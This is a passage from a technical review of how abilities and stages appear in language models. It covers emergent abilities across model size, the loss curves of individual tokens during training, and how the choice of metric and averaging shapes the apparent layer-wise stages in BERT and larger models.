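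The share of successful runs, however, mostly changed gradually with size. Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs 0, and that the chance of success rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.7 at the next. The mean score rises from 27 to 63 per cent, although no run scores either figure, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like an emergent ability, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing the reverse.

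The pattern also appeared in a pretrained language model, although the test was less natural. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output step to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more. The loss on MMLU also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text did not. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the models near zero failed to answer with a valid letter. The clusters therefore largely separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't, and knowledge of the subjects plays a smaller part.

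These results partly support both sides. Individual models differ sharply in whether they have the ability, even on a continuous measure, but there may be no particular size at which models acquire it. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others. They cite sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples during individual training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous measures, including KL divergence and average word length, break at the same time.

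### Forecasts from models that score zero

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made emergent abilities easier to predict by keeping accuracy as the score but giving the models help. One method shows the model a worked solution with some of its words hidden. Another shows the solution to a stronger model and adds that model's logits to those of the model being tested. The help can be reduced continuously to zero, which leaves the original task. Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities.

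On GSM8K, models from an open family called Delphi scored near zero without help until their training compute reached about $10^{22}$ operations. When the models could see half of the solution's words, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about a thousandth of that compute, scored above 7 per cent. Accuracy rose smoothly with both help and compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations to predict the unaided score of a model with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low.

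This largely answers Wei's objection that nobody could forecast exact answers from small models. The flat stretch remains, because the fitted formula itself contains a floor followed by an S-shaped rise. The smooth gains with help are also weaker evidence about unaided ability, since completing a partly shown solution may require different skills from finding one. But the accurate forecasts suggest that the models were making relevant progress while their ordinary scores were still near zero.

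### From model size to layers

The arithmetic of the mirage argument applies to layers as well as to model size, and so does the problem of small test sets. Samples of 100 questions, like those in the study of the Hard Decision Layer, are too small to reveal a small early gain in accuracy.

Du and colleagues' point about guessing also applies to layers. Suppose a middle layer shifts probability from ordinary words to the four option letters in equal parts. The log-probability of the right letter rises and the distribution moves closer to the final one, although the model does not yet favour that letter over the others. To find when the model picks an answer, a researcher should compare the right letter with the other three and know what each measure would show if the model were guessing. Layer curves can also hide cancelling trends like those Wu and Lo found, staying flat while the measure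 rises for some tokens and falls for others.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the underlying loss changes smoothly with model size. They could do so because, as Wei and colleagues note, researchers have traced smooth scaling curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. The same assumption isn't justified for layers, because no comparable law describes how a prediction improves from one layer to the next. Standard training scores only the final output, so a token's prediction can stay unchanged for twenty layers and then change in one. Anyone who attributes a jump between layers to the metric therefore has to measure the underlying margins first.

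Layers are also consecutive parts of one computation, so a researcher can follow one token through the whole model and see whether its margin jumps. A small model and a large one, by contrast, come from separate training runs. Zhao and colleagues point out that even giving both the same random seed creates no meaningful link between them. Successful and failed runs form clusters with few models in between, but no model crosses from one cluster to the other as it grows, the way a token can between two layers.

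Researchers can train a model of almost any size between two others, but the sizes they compare are often far apart. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Wei concedes that denser sampling might smooth the curves. A model has only tens of layers, however, and the only extra point to measure within each one is between its attention and its MLP. Researchers therefore can't keep adding points to check whether a jump between layers is really a steep slope. If the measurement is sound, a change within a single layer is as sudden as this kind of model allows.

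It is harder to establish that a test is sound for layers than for whole models. A test of a finished model scores the output the model was trained to produce, but a test of a middle layer depends on a lens or probe, whose fit to the layer's vectors may change with depth. If the vectors change format in late layers, even a continuous logit margin can jump, so switching from a threshold metric to a continuous one would not reveal that the format caused the jump. The closest parallel among whole models is the Qwen runs that scored near zero on MMLU because they had not learned to reply with a letter.

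Wei's defence of exact match is also weaker for intermediate layers. People have reason to care whether a model's final answer is exactly right because they use it, but hardly anyone uses the provisional answer at layer 15, except in systems that stop early to save computation. The margin is usually more relevant to a claim about how a prediction develops inside the model.

Model size and depth are not fully independent, because larger models usually have more layers. Du and colleagues' smallest models had 12 and their largest had 58. Wei and colleagues suggested that a task may need a number of layers at least proportional to its number of sequential steps. An ability could then appear at a certain size because the model had become deep enough. The addition experiments support this for one task. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful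 runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But Du and colleagues' models with 24, 28 and 58 layers performed alike when their training loss was the same. A task can require a minimum number of layers, but the appearance of an ability in larger models is not by itself evidence of a new stage in their layers.

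## Smooth training loss as a sum of separate learning events

The mirage argument relies on a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. But that loss is a mean over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the loss on individual tokens doesn't. Suppose a model's mean loss is 1. The formula $p = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ then gives the right token a probability of 0.37, but the model might have a loss of 0 on half of the tokens and 2 on the rest, which means probabilities of 1 and 0.14. Its mean loss could fall because every token gets slightly easier to predict, or because the loss on a few tokens at a time drops from 2 to 0.

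If loss drops on a few tokens at a time, the smooth loss curve is another example of the averaging effect, with training time or model size on the horizontal axis instead of layers. Training time is convenient to study because researchers can save a model hundreds of times during training and measure the loss on the same tokens each time.

### Discrete skills and power laws

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in which models improve by sudden steps, the quantization model. It makes three assumptions. What a model knows consists of separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and the model either has a skill or lacks it. Models acquire the most useful skills first. And the skills' frequencies of use follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common skill matters for a share

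$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of tokens, where $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that its loss is $b$ before the model acquires that skill and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ skills then has a mean loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

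Suppose each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from $b$ to $a$. The mean loss then exceeds $a$ by $(b-a)$ times the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. If the $n$th skill learned applies to a fraction $p_n \propto n^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens, learning it lowers the mean abruptly by $(b-a)\,p_n$, but once $n$ is large these drops are too small to see. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the loss above $a$ falls as a power law in size with exponent $\alpha$. If a skill instead requires a fixed number of examples, the exponent for the amount of data is smaller, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, because a rare skill needs much more text before enough examples turn up.

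The power law doesn't depend on the skills arriving suddenly, though. Suppose that when the model has got as far as skill $n$, a share $h(k/n)$ of the avoidable loss on skill $k$ remains, where $h$ is close to 0 for much commoner skills and close to 1 for much rarer ones. Then

$$L_n - a \;\approx\; \frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\; n^{-\alpha} \int_0^\infty u^{-(\alpha+1)}\,h(u)\,du.$$

The integral is a constant if $h$ shrinks fast enough near zero. If learning is sudden, $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 1$. A gradual $h$ gives the same exponent, so a power law in the mean loss is not evidence that models learn in steps.

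### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task of 500 problems to check that steps can add up to a power law. Each input starts with 500 bits, and the single bit that is on identifies the problem. The next 100 bits are random, and the network has to compute whether the number of ones among three of them is odd or even. Each problem uses its own three bits, chosen at random. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common problem makes up about 35 per cent of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

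When small networks with one hidden layer were trained on this task, the loss on each problem stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for common problems than for rare ones. The mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The same pattern appeared across networks of different widths and across training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. A network learned a given problem only if it was above a certain size.

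Parity problems favour sudden learning. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about whether their sum is odd, so a network that has found only part of the rule can only guess. The experiment shows that sudden steps can produce a smooth power law, but it doesn't show that predicting text consists of such problems.

The theory also predicts the exponents only roughly, even here. For training steps, the predicted exponent was about 0.29 and the observed one was about 0.45. One reason is that rare problems took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes, but this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35.

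### Ten million tokens of ordinary text

To study real language models, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of the estimate because it didn't fit the trend. With an exponent this small, a model would need ten times as many skills to reduce its loss by 17 per cent, assuming the loss has no lower limit above zero.

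For some tokens, as for the parity problems, the loss dropped at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and interpret them as depending on a single skill. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. The researchers call these tokens polygenic and suggest that many skills each help a little in predicting them.

This interpretation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that it might be simpler to treat improvement as smooth than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden steps.

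The drops in loss on individual tokens are uncertain too. Neighbouring models in the series differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, and there was only one training run at each size. The loss on a token could appear to drop suddenly because one model happened to predict it badly and the next predicted it well. Michaud and colleagues give this warning and say that several runs per size would show whether the average over runs falls smoothly.

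They also tried to find the skills directly, by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly and grouping those for which training would adjust the model's weights in similar ways. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The difference is within the method's error, but that error is large. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The tokens in this test also had almost no loss left, while most of the mean loss that the theory is supposed to explain comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits.

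### Repeated runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, repeated their training runs, which the Pythia analysis did not, but they studied changes over training time rather than across model sizes. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with different initial weights and a different order of text each time. They measured the loss on a million tokens in context at each of 222 checkpoints per run.

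The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes tended to recur across runs. A typical token's loss curve from the first run was closer to its own curve from a second run than to 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves. Much of the irregularity in a single token's curve is therefore not random noise.

The text the model has just seen doesn't explain it either, because each run shuffled the text differently. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can make some improvements only after it has learned something else. In the basic quantization model, by contrast, the order of learning depends only on how often each skill is useful.

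Some of the sudden changes made predictions worse. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens that the models predicted very well by the end of training but had partly "forgotten" earlier. For 92 per cent of them, the loss at some point jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. These curves can't be described as a single step or a series of downward steps.

### A learning time for every token

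Wang and colleagues took the idea to larger models in June 2026, with more than 110 training runs. They describe the loss on token $i$ after $t$ training steps by a sigmoid, which is the logistic curve from the layer examples turned upside down:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right].$$

The loss starts on a plateau and falls by $\Delta_i$ to $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The fall is centred at $\tau_i$, the token's learning time, and has sharpness $\lambda_i$.

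They fitted such curves to validation tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. In 50 further runs they varied the amount of training text from 1 to 35 billion tokens, and in another 60 they varied model size from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. For these two sets they drew each token's curve across separately trained models, so a step in the curve is a difference between models, not an event during one model's training.

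In all three cases, the average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the measured mean loss. When Wang and colleagues aligned the falls in loss at their centres, the average shape was much the same for tokens learned early and late. Learning times varied widely. Many were early, and the long tail of late ones roughly followed a power law. They used the convolution formula to combine this distribution with one shared shape, and the result closely matched the slope of the mean loss.

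The learning times also follow a plausible order. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, and tokens from reasoning texts and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required a long context.

Wang and colleagues then used learning times to choose training text. They estimated these times for a billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, and ranked passages by how many of their tokens the model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking passages and fewer of the low-ranking ones, validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

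This is good evidence that learning times are useful, but it doesn't test whether the loss on individual tokens falls abruptly. Passages whose loss is about to fall fastest are a good choice for the next stage of training even if the loss on every token falls gradually.

### What a single sigmoid can miss

The sigmoid can describe only one main change per token, but most of the Pythia tokens improved at several model sizes. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by presenting the sigmoid as extracting the dominant change from a noisy curve, not as describing the curve exactly. That makes it important to know how much of each curve the sigmoid leaves out.

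They don't report how well the sigmoids fit across all tokens. They do give an $R^2$ of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 is perfect, but it measures the fit of the rebuilt slope of the mean loss and comes from models with only 19 million parameters. The rebuilding would succeed whether the falls in token loss were gradual or sharp, as long as the size and sharpness of a token's fall are unrelated to its learning time. The match between the averaged fits and the mean loss is also weak evidence, because errors on individual tokens can cancel.

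Suppose a token's loss falls in two equal jumps, at steps 40,000 and 60,000 of a 100,000-step run. The best-fitting sigmoid is centred near step 50,000 and takes roughly 30,000 steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its fall. The fit turns two abrupt changes into one gradual one and puts the token's learning time in the middle of a plateau. If other tokens jump at other times, these errors will largely average out.

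The shared shape has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, and the average fall for each had almost the same shape as the overall average (a similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means identical). But averages over many tokens can agree closely even when individual tokens differ. If the falls come from the fitted curves, as the formulas suggest, the fitting also produces some of the agreement, because all sigmoids have the same shape apart from height and width.

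The individual curves in the paper show clear falls. The main collection has 50, five from each of ten intervals of learning time, but Wang and colleagues picked "high-signal" examples, so we can't tell from these how common such curves are. They have published the loss curves of a million tokens, which others could use to find out.

The width of a typical fall is also unclear. A sigmoid with sharpness $\lambda$ takes $4.4/\lambda$ units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its fall, so the median sharpness of 0.313 gives a width of 14 units. The paper doesn't say whether a unit is one checkpoint, 1,000 training steps or something else, so the width doesn't show what fraction of the run a typical change takes or how abrupt it is.

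### Linear and logarithmic time

Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the horizontal axis. Wang and colleagues fit their sigmoids on a linear scale of training steps, while Chang and colleagues use a logarithmic one. In a run of 300,000 steps, a fall in loss between steps 1,000 and 3,000 takes up less than 1 per cent of a linear axis, but 14 per cent of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 100. A fall between steps 100,000 and 200,000 takes up 33 per cent of the linear axis and 9 per cent of the logarithmic one. Early changes therefore look more sudden on a linear axis, and late changes look more sudden on a logarithmic one. An early and a late fall that have the same width on one scale will have different widths on the other.

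On a linear axis of training steps, a power law can look like a sudden drop. Suppose the loss on one token is proportional to $t^{-1/2}$. It then falls by a factor of ten between steps 1,000 and 100,000, but 61 per cent of that fall happens by step 5,000, in the first 4 per cent of the interval. A sigmoid centred early in training would capture much of the fall. But no power law of this kind stays flat for half of the run and then drops, so the best evidence for localised learning is the tokens that the model learns late, after a long plateau.

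*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a break that appears on a linear axis, so it can't be an effect of logarithmic rescaling. The break does not appear in the mean loss. The model has only 3.6 million parameters and predicts single characters, so this result adds little to the evidence about large models.

Chang and Bergen fitted sigmoids to curves averaged over all the occurrences of a word. Chang and colleagues later fitted curves for single occurrences, which had both peaks and dips, so they replaced the sigmoids with flexible curves with 25 segments. A sigmoid may therefore fit an average over contexts better than it fits the curve for any single context.

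*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) more directly disputes Wang and colleagues' claim, based on a few representative curves, that individual tokens do not follow power laws. It followed the loss on individual tokens in OLMo-2, an open model, trained on different amounts of text. The curves were often noisy and had "no obvious shared parametric form", but power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well.

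Part of this disagreement may come from noise, which lets several formulas fit the same curve about equally well. A fair comparison would fit a sigmoid, a power law and a curve with several steps to the same unselected tokens, then test each on held-out checkpoints. Until someone does that, it is safer to conclude that many tokens have one localised fall in loss than that most do. In both studies, the mean loss follows a much more regular curve than the loss on individual tokens.

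### A power law without sudden learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* how a power law can arise without separate skills. They trained a one-layer network to reproduce the output probabilities of a fixed "teacher" network, which puts nearly all the probability on one answer for each input. The trained network soon gets the relative sizes of its logits about right. After that, training mainly scales up all the logits, which makes the softmax predictions more confident.

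Let $\beta$ be the overall size of the logits. While $\beta$ is large but still far below the teacher's, the mean loss is proportional to $1/\beta$. The gradient, which drives further growth, is proportional to $1/\beta^2$. This gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \propto t^{1/3} \quad \text{and} \quad L \propto t^{-1/3}.$$

The network improves more slowly as it becomes more confident. The inputs in this model are random numbers with no power law in them, and the exponent doesn't depend on the details of the data.

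This power law also appears only after averaging over inputs. For a single input, the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ measures the best answer's lead over the runner-up. The loss therefore shrinks faster for inputs with a larger $d$, and averaging over all values of $d$ gives $1/\beta$. So tokens that each improve gradually, at different speeds, can produce the same kind of smooth mean loss as tokens whose losses drop suddenly at different times.

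Liu and colleagues report that the Pythia models' loss follows the one-third law during training, but Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of only 0.037 to 0.06 for the same family. The difference is probably due to the floor, the loss that no model can avoid. Liu and colleagues' theory describes only the loss above the floor, while the smaller exponents seem to describe the total loss. If the total is $2 + t^{-1/3}$, it falls from 2.46 to 2.22 between $t = 10$ and $t = 100$, which looks like a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Because the exponent depends so much on whether the floor is subtracted, it can't settle which theory is right.

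Experiments that change the data are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten levels of difficulty. When each level had the same number of expressions, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, so the mix of difficulties affects the shape of the loss curve.

They also paused training at several points and resumed it with extra examples that the model was due to learn next. The model reached the same loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. The fitted learning times moved earlier, while the individual falls in loss stayed about as steep. On this task, the timing of separate changes largely determines how fast the mean loss falls. But each expression has one right answer, as in the parity task, and the right answer is less clear-cut in ordinary text.

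### From training time to depth

These studies show that in models with billions of parameters, the mean loss can closely follow a simple formula even when the loss curves for individual tokens look quite different. Similarly, a smooth curve across layers, when averaged over tokens, does not show that each token's prediction develops smoothly.

Separate learning events during training don't show that predictions change abruptly from layer to layer. Training changes the model's weights, whereas the weights stay fixed as a prediction forms across the layers. A model could learn a token suddenly at step 50,000 and still, after training, build up the logit margin for that token a little at every layer. It could also learn a token slowly because one decisive layer gains strength over thousands of steps, and the margin would then jump at that layer in the finished model.

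Models learn frequent tokens earlier in training, and in a rough parallel, Gupta and colleagues found that common function words settle in earlier layers. But both findings show when tokens change on average, not how abruptly.

Fitting a sigmoid to each token would also be harder across layers than across checkpoints, because there are far fewer points. Chang and colleagues had 222 checkpoints for each run of their 124-million-parameter model. GPT-2 Small, which has the same design and size, has only 12 layers. A sigmoid with four adjustable numbers can fit 12 points fairly well even when the underlying change is not a single step.

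## How the choice of examples moves an apparent stage

A layer curve also depends on which examples are averaged. If most tokens in one text change early and most tokens in another change late, the same model will produce different curves, and a researcher may place the boundary between stages at a different layer for each text. Researchers ran into this problem with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

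### The average order of tasks in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. It labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, identified the names of people and places, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

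They trained a series of probes for each task. The first used only the token vectors that enter the model. The next could also use layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on to the top. If $S(l)$ is the score of the probe that can use everything up to layer $l$, adding that layer brings a gain of $\Delta(l) = S(l) - S(l-1)$. The expected layer is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

$$E[l] = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta(l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta(l)}.$$

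Suppose a probe labels 80 per cent of examples correctly from the token vectors alone, and its accuracy rises to 90, 94 and 96 per cent after layers 1, 2 and 3, then stops rising. The gains are 10, 4 and 2 points, so the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 6)/16 = 1.5.

If each example goes from wrong to right once and stays right, the expected layer is the mean layer at which examples become right. This mean covers only the examples that change, which here are 16 per cent of the total. The 80 per cent that were right from the start and the 4 per cent that never become right do not affect it.

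In practice, the differences between layers can come from a small share of the tokens. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) used 26 probes, 13 for each of two BERT models, to label parts of speech in Dutch text. All 26 probes labelled the same 85 per cent of the test tokens correctly. Every difference in accuracy between layers therefore came from the other 1,720 tokens, which had a higher share of proper nouns and a lower share of punctuation than the full text.

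Tenney and colleagues found that the stages followed the traditional order on average: parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles, coreference. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an "emergent consensus" that large language models process syntax before meaning, and partially confirms it. But not every linguistic property fits this order. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes could read a word's inflection throughout each of 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B.

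Tenney and colleagues also traced single sentences, and some of these broke the average order, in which entity labels come before semantic roles. In one that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes had identified the semantic role of "toronto", the thing being acted on, by layer 2 or 3. The entity label settled later, changing from a place to an organisation, the sports team, between layers 3 and 7. Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the higher-level information to revise the lower-level decision. The order of events fits that explanation, but probes can't show that one result caused the other.

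In another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the subject is a broadcaster called China Today. The probes' part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and their entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. They began to favour the role of agent only in layers 6 to 9. Unlike the previous example, this sentence follows the average order, so no single order holds for every sentence in BERT.

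### Seven tasks and 196 orders

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the average results but questioned what they mean. The tasks differ in kind and in how far apart the relevant words are. A name is usually a few neighbouring words, while a verb can be far from its object. Slobodkin and colleagues call this distance the context length and measure it from the first relevant token to the last.

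Researchers trained probes for seven tasks on the 12-layer version of BERT, then calculated the expected layer for test examples of different lengths. As they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on) and classifying the relation between two phrases. A task could therefore appear to belong to a higher layer just because its test set contained longer examples.

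Within each of four length bands, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than entity recognition. But if all the dependency examples are nine or more tokens long and all the entity examples are three to five tokens long, dependency parsing has the higher expected layer. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Less extreme samples can also move an apparent stage. The figures in this table are invented, with the same total gain in accuracy for every band.

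| Context length | Expected layer, dependencies | Expected layer, entities | Share of dependency examples | Share of entity examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 60% |
| 3–5 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 6–8 | 5 | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 6 | 8 | 50% | 0% |
| All lengths | 4.8 | 3.3 | 100% | 100% |

Dependencies come earlier in every row except the last, where they come 1.5 layers later. Half of the dependency examples are in the longest band, while most of the entity examples are in the shortest. If the total gain differs between bands, the overall figure also gives more weight to bands with larger gains, so easy examples that are right from the start hardly affect it.

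Slobodkin and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one is to compare the tasks within each band and report all the results. The other is to impose one distribution of lengths on both tasks. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ and length bands $c$, this gives

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(E[l \mid c, t_2] - E[l \mid c, t_1]\big)\,P(c \mid t_1),$$

where NDE stands for natural direct effect, a term from causal analysis, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples in band $c$. With the entity lengths imposed on both tasks in the table, dependencies have an expected layer of 2.6 and entities 3.3. With the dependency lengths, the figures are 4.8 and 6.25. Dependencies come first either way, but the gap doubles from 0.7 layers to 1.45. If the bands had disagreed about which task comes first, the choice of lengths could have decided the order.

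In the real data, applying one task's lengths to both tasks in a pair could make the gap between them more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. Another gap shrank by 86 per cent, from about 0.85 layers to 0.12. For some pairs, the order of the two tasks reversed.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks by giving each task any mix of lengths. In one of them, entity recognition comes after semantic roles, as it did in the Toronto sentence. But seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so 96 per cent of them could not be produced this way. Many of the 196 also need mixes that no ordinary text would contain. The average order therefore depends on the mix of lengths as well as on BERT, but changing the mix can alter it only within narrow limits.

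Whether to adjust for length depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know when BERT usually resolves dependencies in newspaper text should keep the lengths found in newspapers. But someone who claims that BERT has a parsing stage below an entity stage needs to show that the difference doesn't come from length. Length is only one possible factor, and Slobodkin and colleagues recommend applying the same methods to others.

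### Changing the text without changing the model

Curves averaged over a corpus have the same problem. The average counts every token equally, so common words, which tend to settle early, influence it most.

Suppose that a 32-layer model settles on common words at layer 8 and on names and numbers at layer 24, whatever the text.

| Text | Common words | Names and numbers | Mean settling layer | Layer with the steepest rise |
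|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 75% | 25% | 12 | 8 |
| Sports results | 40% | 60% | 17.6 | 24 |

In the story, the share of settled tokens rises to 75 per cent at layer 8 and to 100 per cent at layer 24. In the sports results, the larger rise comes at layer 24. A researcher who places the boundary at the steepest rise would therefore put it at layer 8 for the story and layer 24 for the sports results, a difference of half the model's depth, even though the model treats each kind of token the same way in both texts. If a text had nearly equal numbers of the two kinds of token, replacing a few words could move the boundary.

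More generally, if a share $\pi_k$ of the tokens belongs to kind $k$, and $\bar y_k(l)$ is the layer curve for that kind alone, the overall curve is

$$\bar y(l) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\bar y_k(l).$$

If a second text has shares $\pi'_k$ but the same curve for each kind, its average differs from the first by $\sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\,\bar y_k(l)$. To remove this effect, one can report the curve for each kind or use the same shares for both texts, much as Slobodkin and colleagues did with length. Lad and colleagues based their four stages partly on averages over one public corpus, so a different mix of text might shift the stages' approximate boundaries.

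The mix is harder to control when models write the text themselves. Hu averages the settling layer over all positions a model generates in a run. Two models given the same prompt will write different words, so their averages may differ because of the words as well as the models. The run in which Llama kept repeating a short cycle is an extreme case. Giving every model the same text would remove this source of difference.

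Changing the text doesn't always move an apparent stage. De Vries and colleagues ran probes on two Dutch collections from different genres, with equivalent labels. The probes' layer weights were mostly the same for both collections, in part-of-speech labelling and in dependency parsing. The most heavily weighted layer was always earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one, and the choice of examples can't explain this difference because both models processed the same examples.

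Even for a single task, a different mix of words could shift the curve of probe scores across layers. De Vries and colleagues found that scores kept improving for more layers on verbs than on nouns, while scores on adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers.

### Averaging before or after measuring

So far, each layer curve has been an average of separate measurements. Some researchers instead average the tokens' vectors first and then measure the result. If $f$ is the measure and $h_i(l)$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $l$, the two procedures give

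$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f\big(h_i(l)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i(l)\Big).$$

These are always equal if $f$ is linear, but probability, entropy, rank and the angle between two vectors are all nonlinear.

Suppose a model has to choose between two words, and the logit margin for the first word starts at 0 for every token. Between layers 10 and 20, the margin rises to +8 for half of the tokens and falls to −8 for the other half. The entropy of each token's prediction drops from 1 bit to about 0.004 bits, and so does the mean entropy. But the average margin is 0 at every layer. If the margin is a linear function of the vector, the prediction from the averaged vector therefore has an entropy of 1 bit at every layer. Averaging the vectors before computing the entropy hides the change that the mean entropy shows.

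When the tokens differ only a little, the gap between the two results is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,f''(\bar m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m),$$

where $m$ is the margin, $\bar m$ is its mean, and $f''$ measures how sharply the function bends there. The variance across tokens usually changes with depth, so the gap does too. A bend in one curve may therefore be missing from the other.

Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, define stages using vectors averaged over tokens. They argue that a model's layers form three segments, which they call local, intermediate and global. They studied eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 3,631 paragraphs from Wikipedia. To find boundaries, they looked for peaks in a combined measure of the drop in similarity between neighbouring layers, the change in probe scores and the change in attention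 patterns.

Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure, compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. If each input is the average of a paragraph's tokens, the measure picks up changes the tokens share and misses those that cancel out. For example, if a paragraph has 100 tokens whose vectors are each 10 units long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 1 unit long. If a layer then adds the same 1-unit vector to every token, perhaps to mark the topic, each token's vector turns by about 6 degrees, but the average can turn by 45 degrees. A boundary found this way may be real, but individual tokens may not change much there.

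Every model had two peaks, as the theory predicted, but their positions were very uncertain. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the boundaries were at layers 10 and 23. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, the 95 per cent interval ran from layer 2 to 24 for the first boundary and from 8 to 30 for the second. The intervals were 17 to 60 layers wide in seven of the eight models. In Qwen1.5-7B, the reported first boundary was at layer 2, outside its interval of 3 to 23.

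Zhang and colleagues take the wide intervals to mean that the transitions are diffuse. But several peaks of similar height would also produce wide intervals. If they resampled paragraphs, the choice of text alone could be moving the boundaries across most of the model.

Zhang and colleagues also report a misleading average over models. Their theory suggested that the three segments should take up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the layers, and the average over the eight models was close, at 24, 38 and 38 per cent. But the last segment took up 78 per cent of the layers in Qwen1.5-14B and 14 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the close match a statistical artefact, because the models' deviations cancel out in the average.

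### A sharp transition in 144 similar prompts

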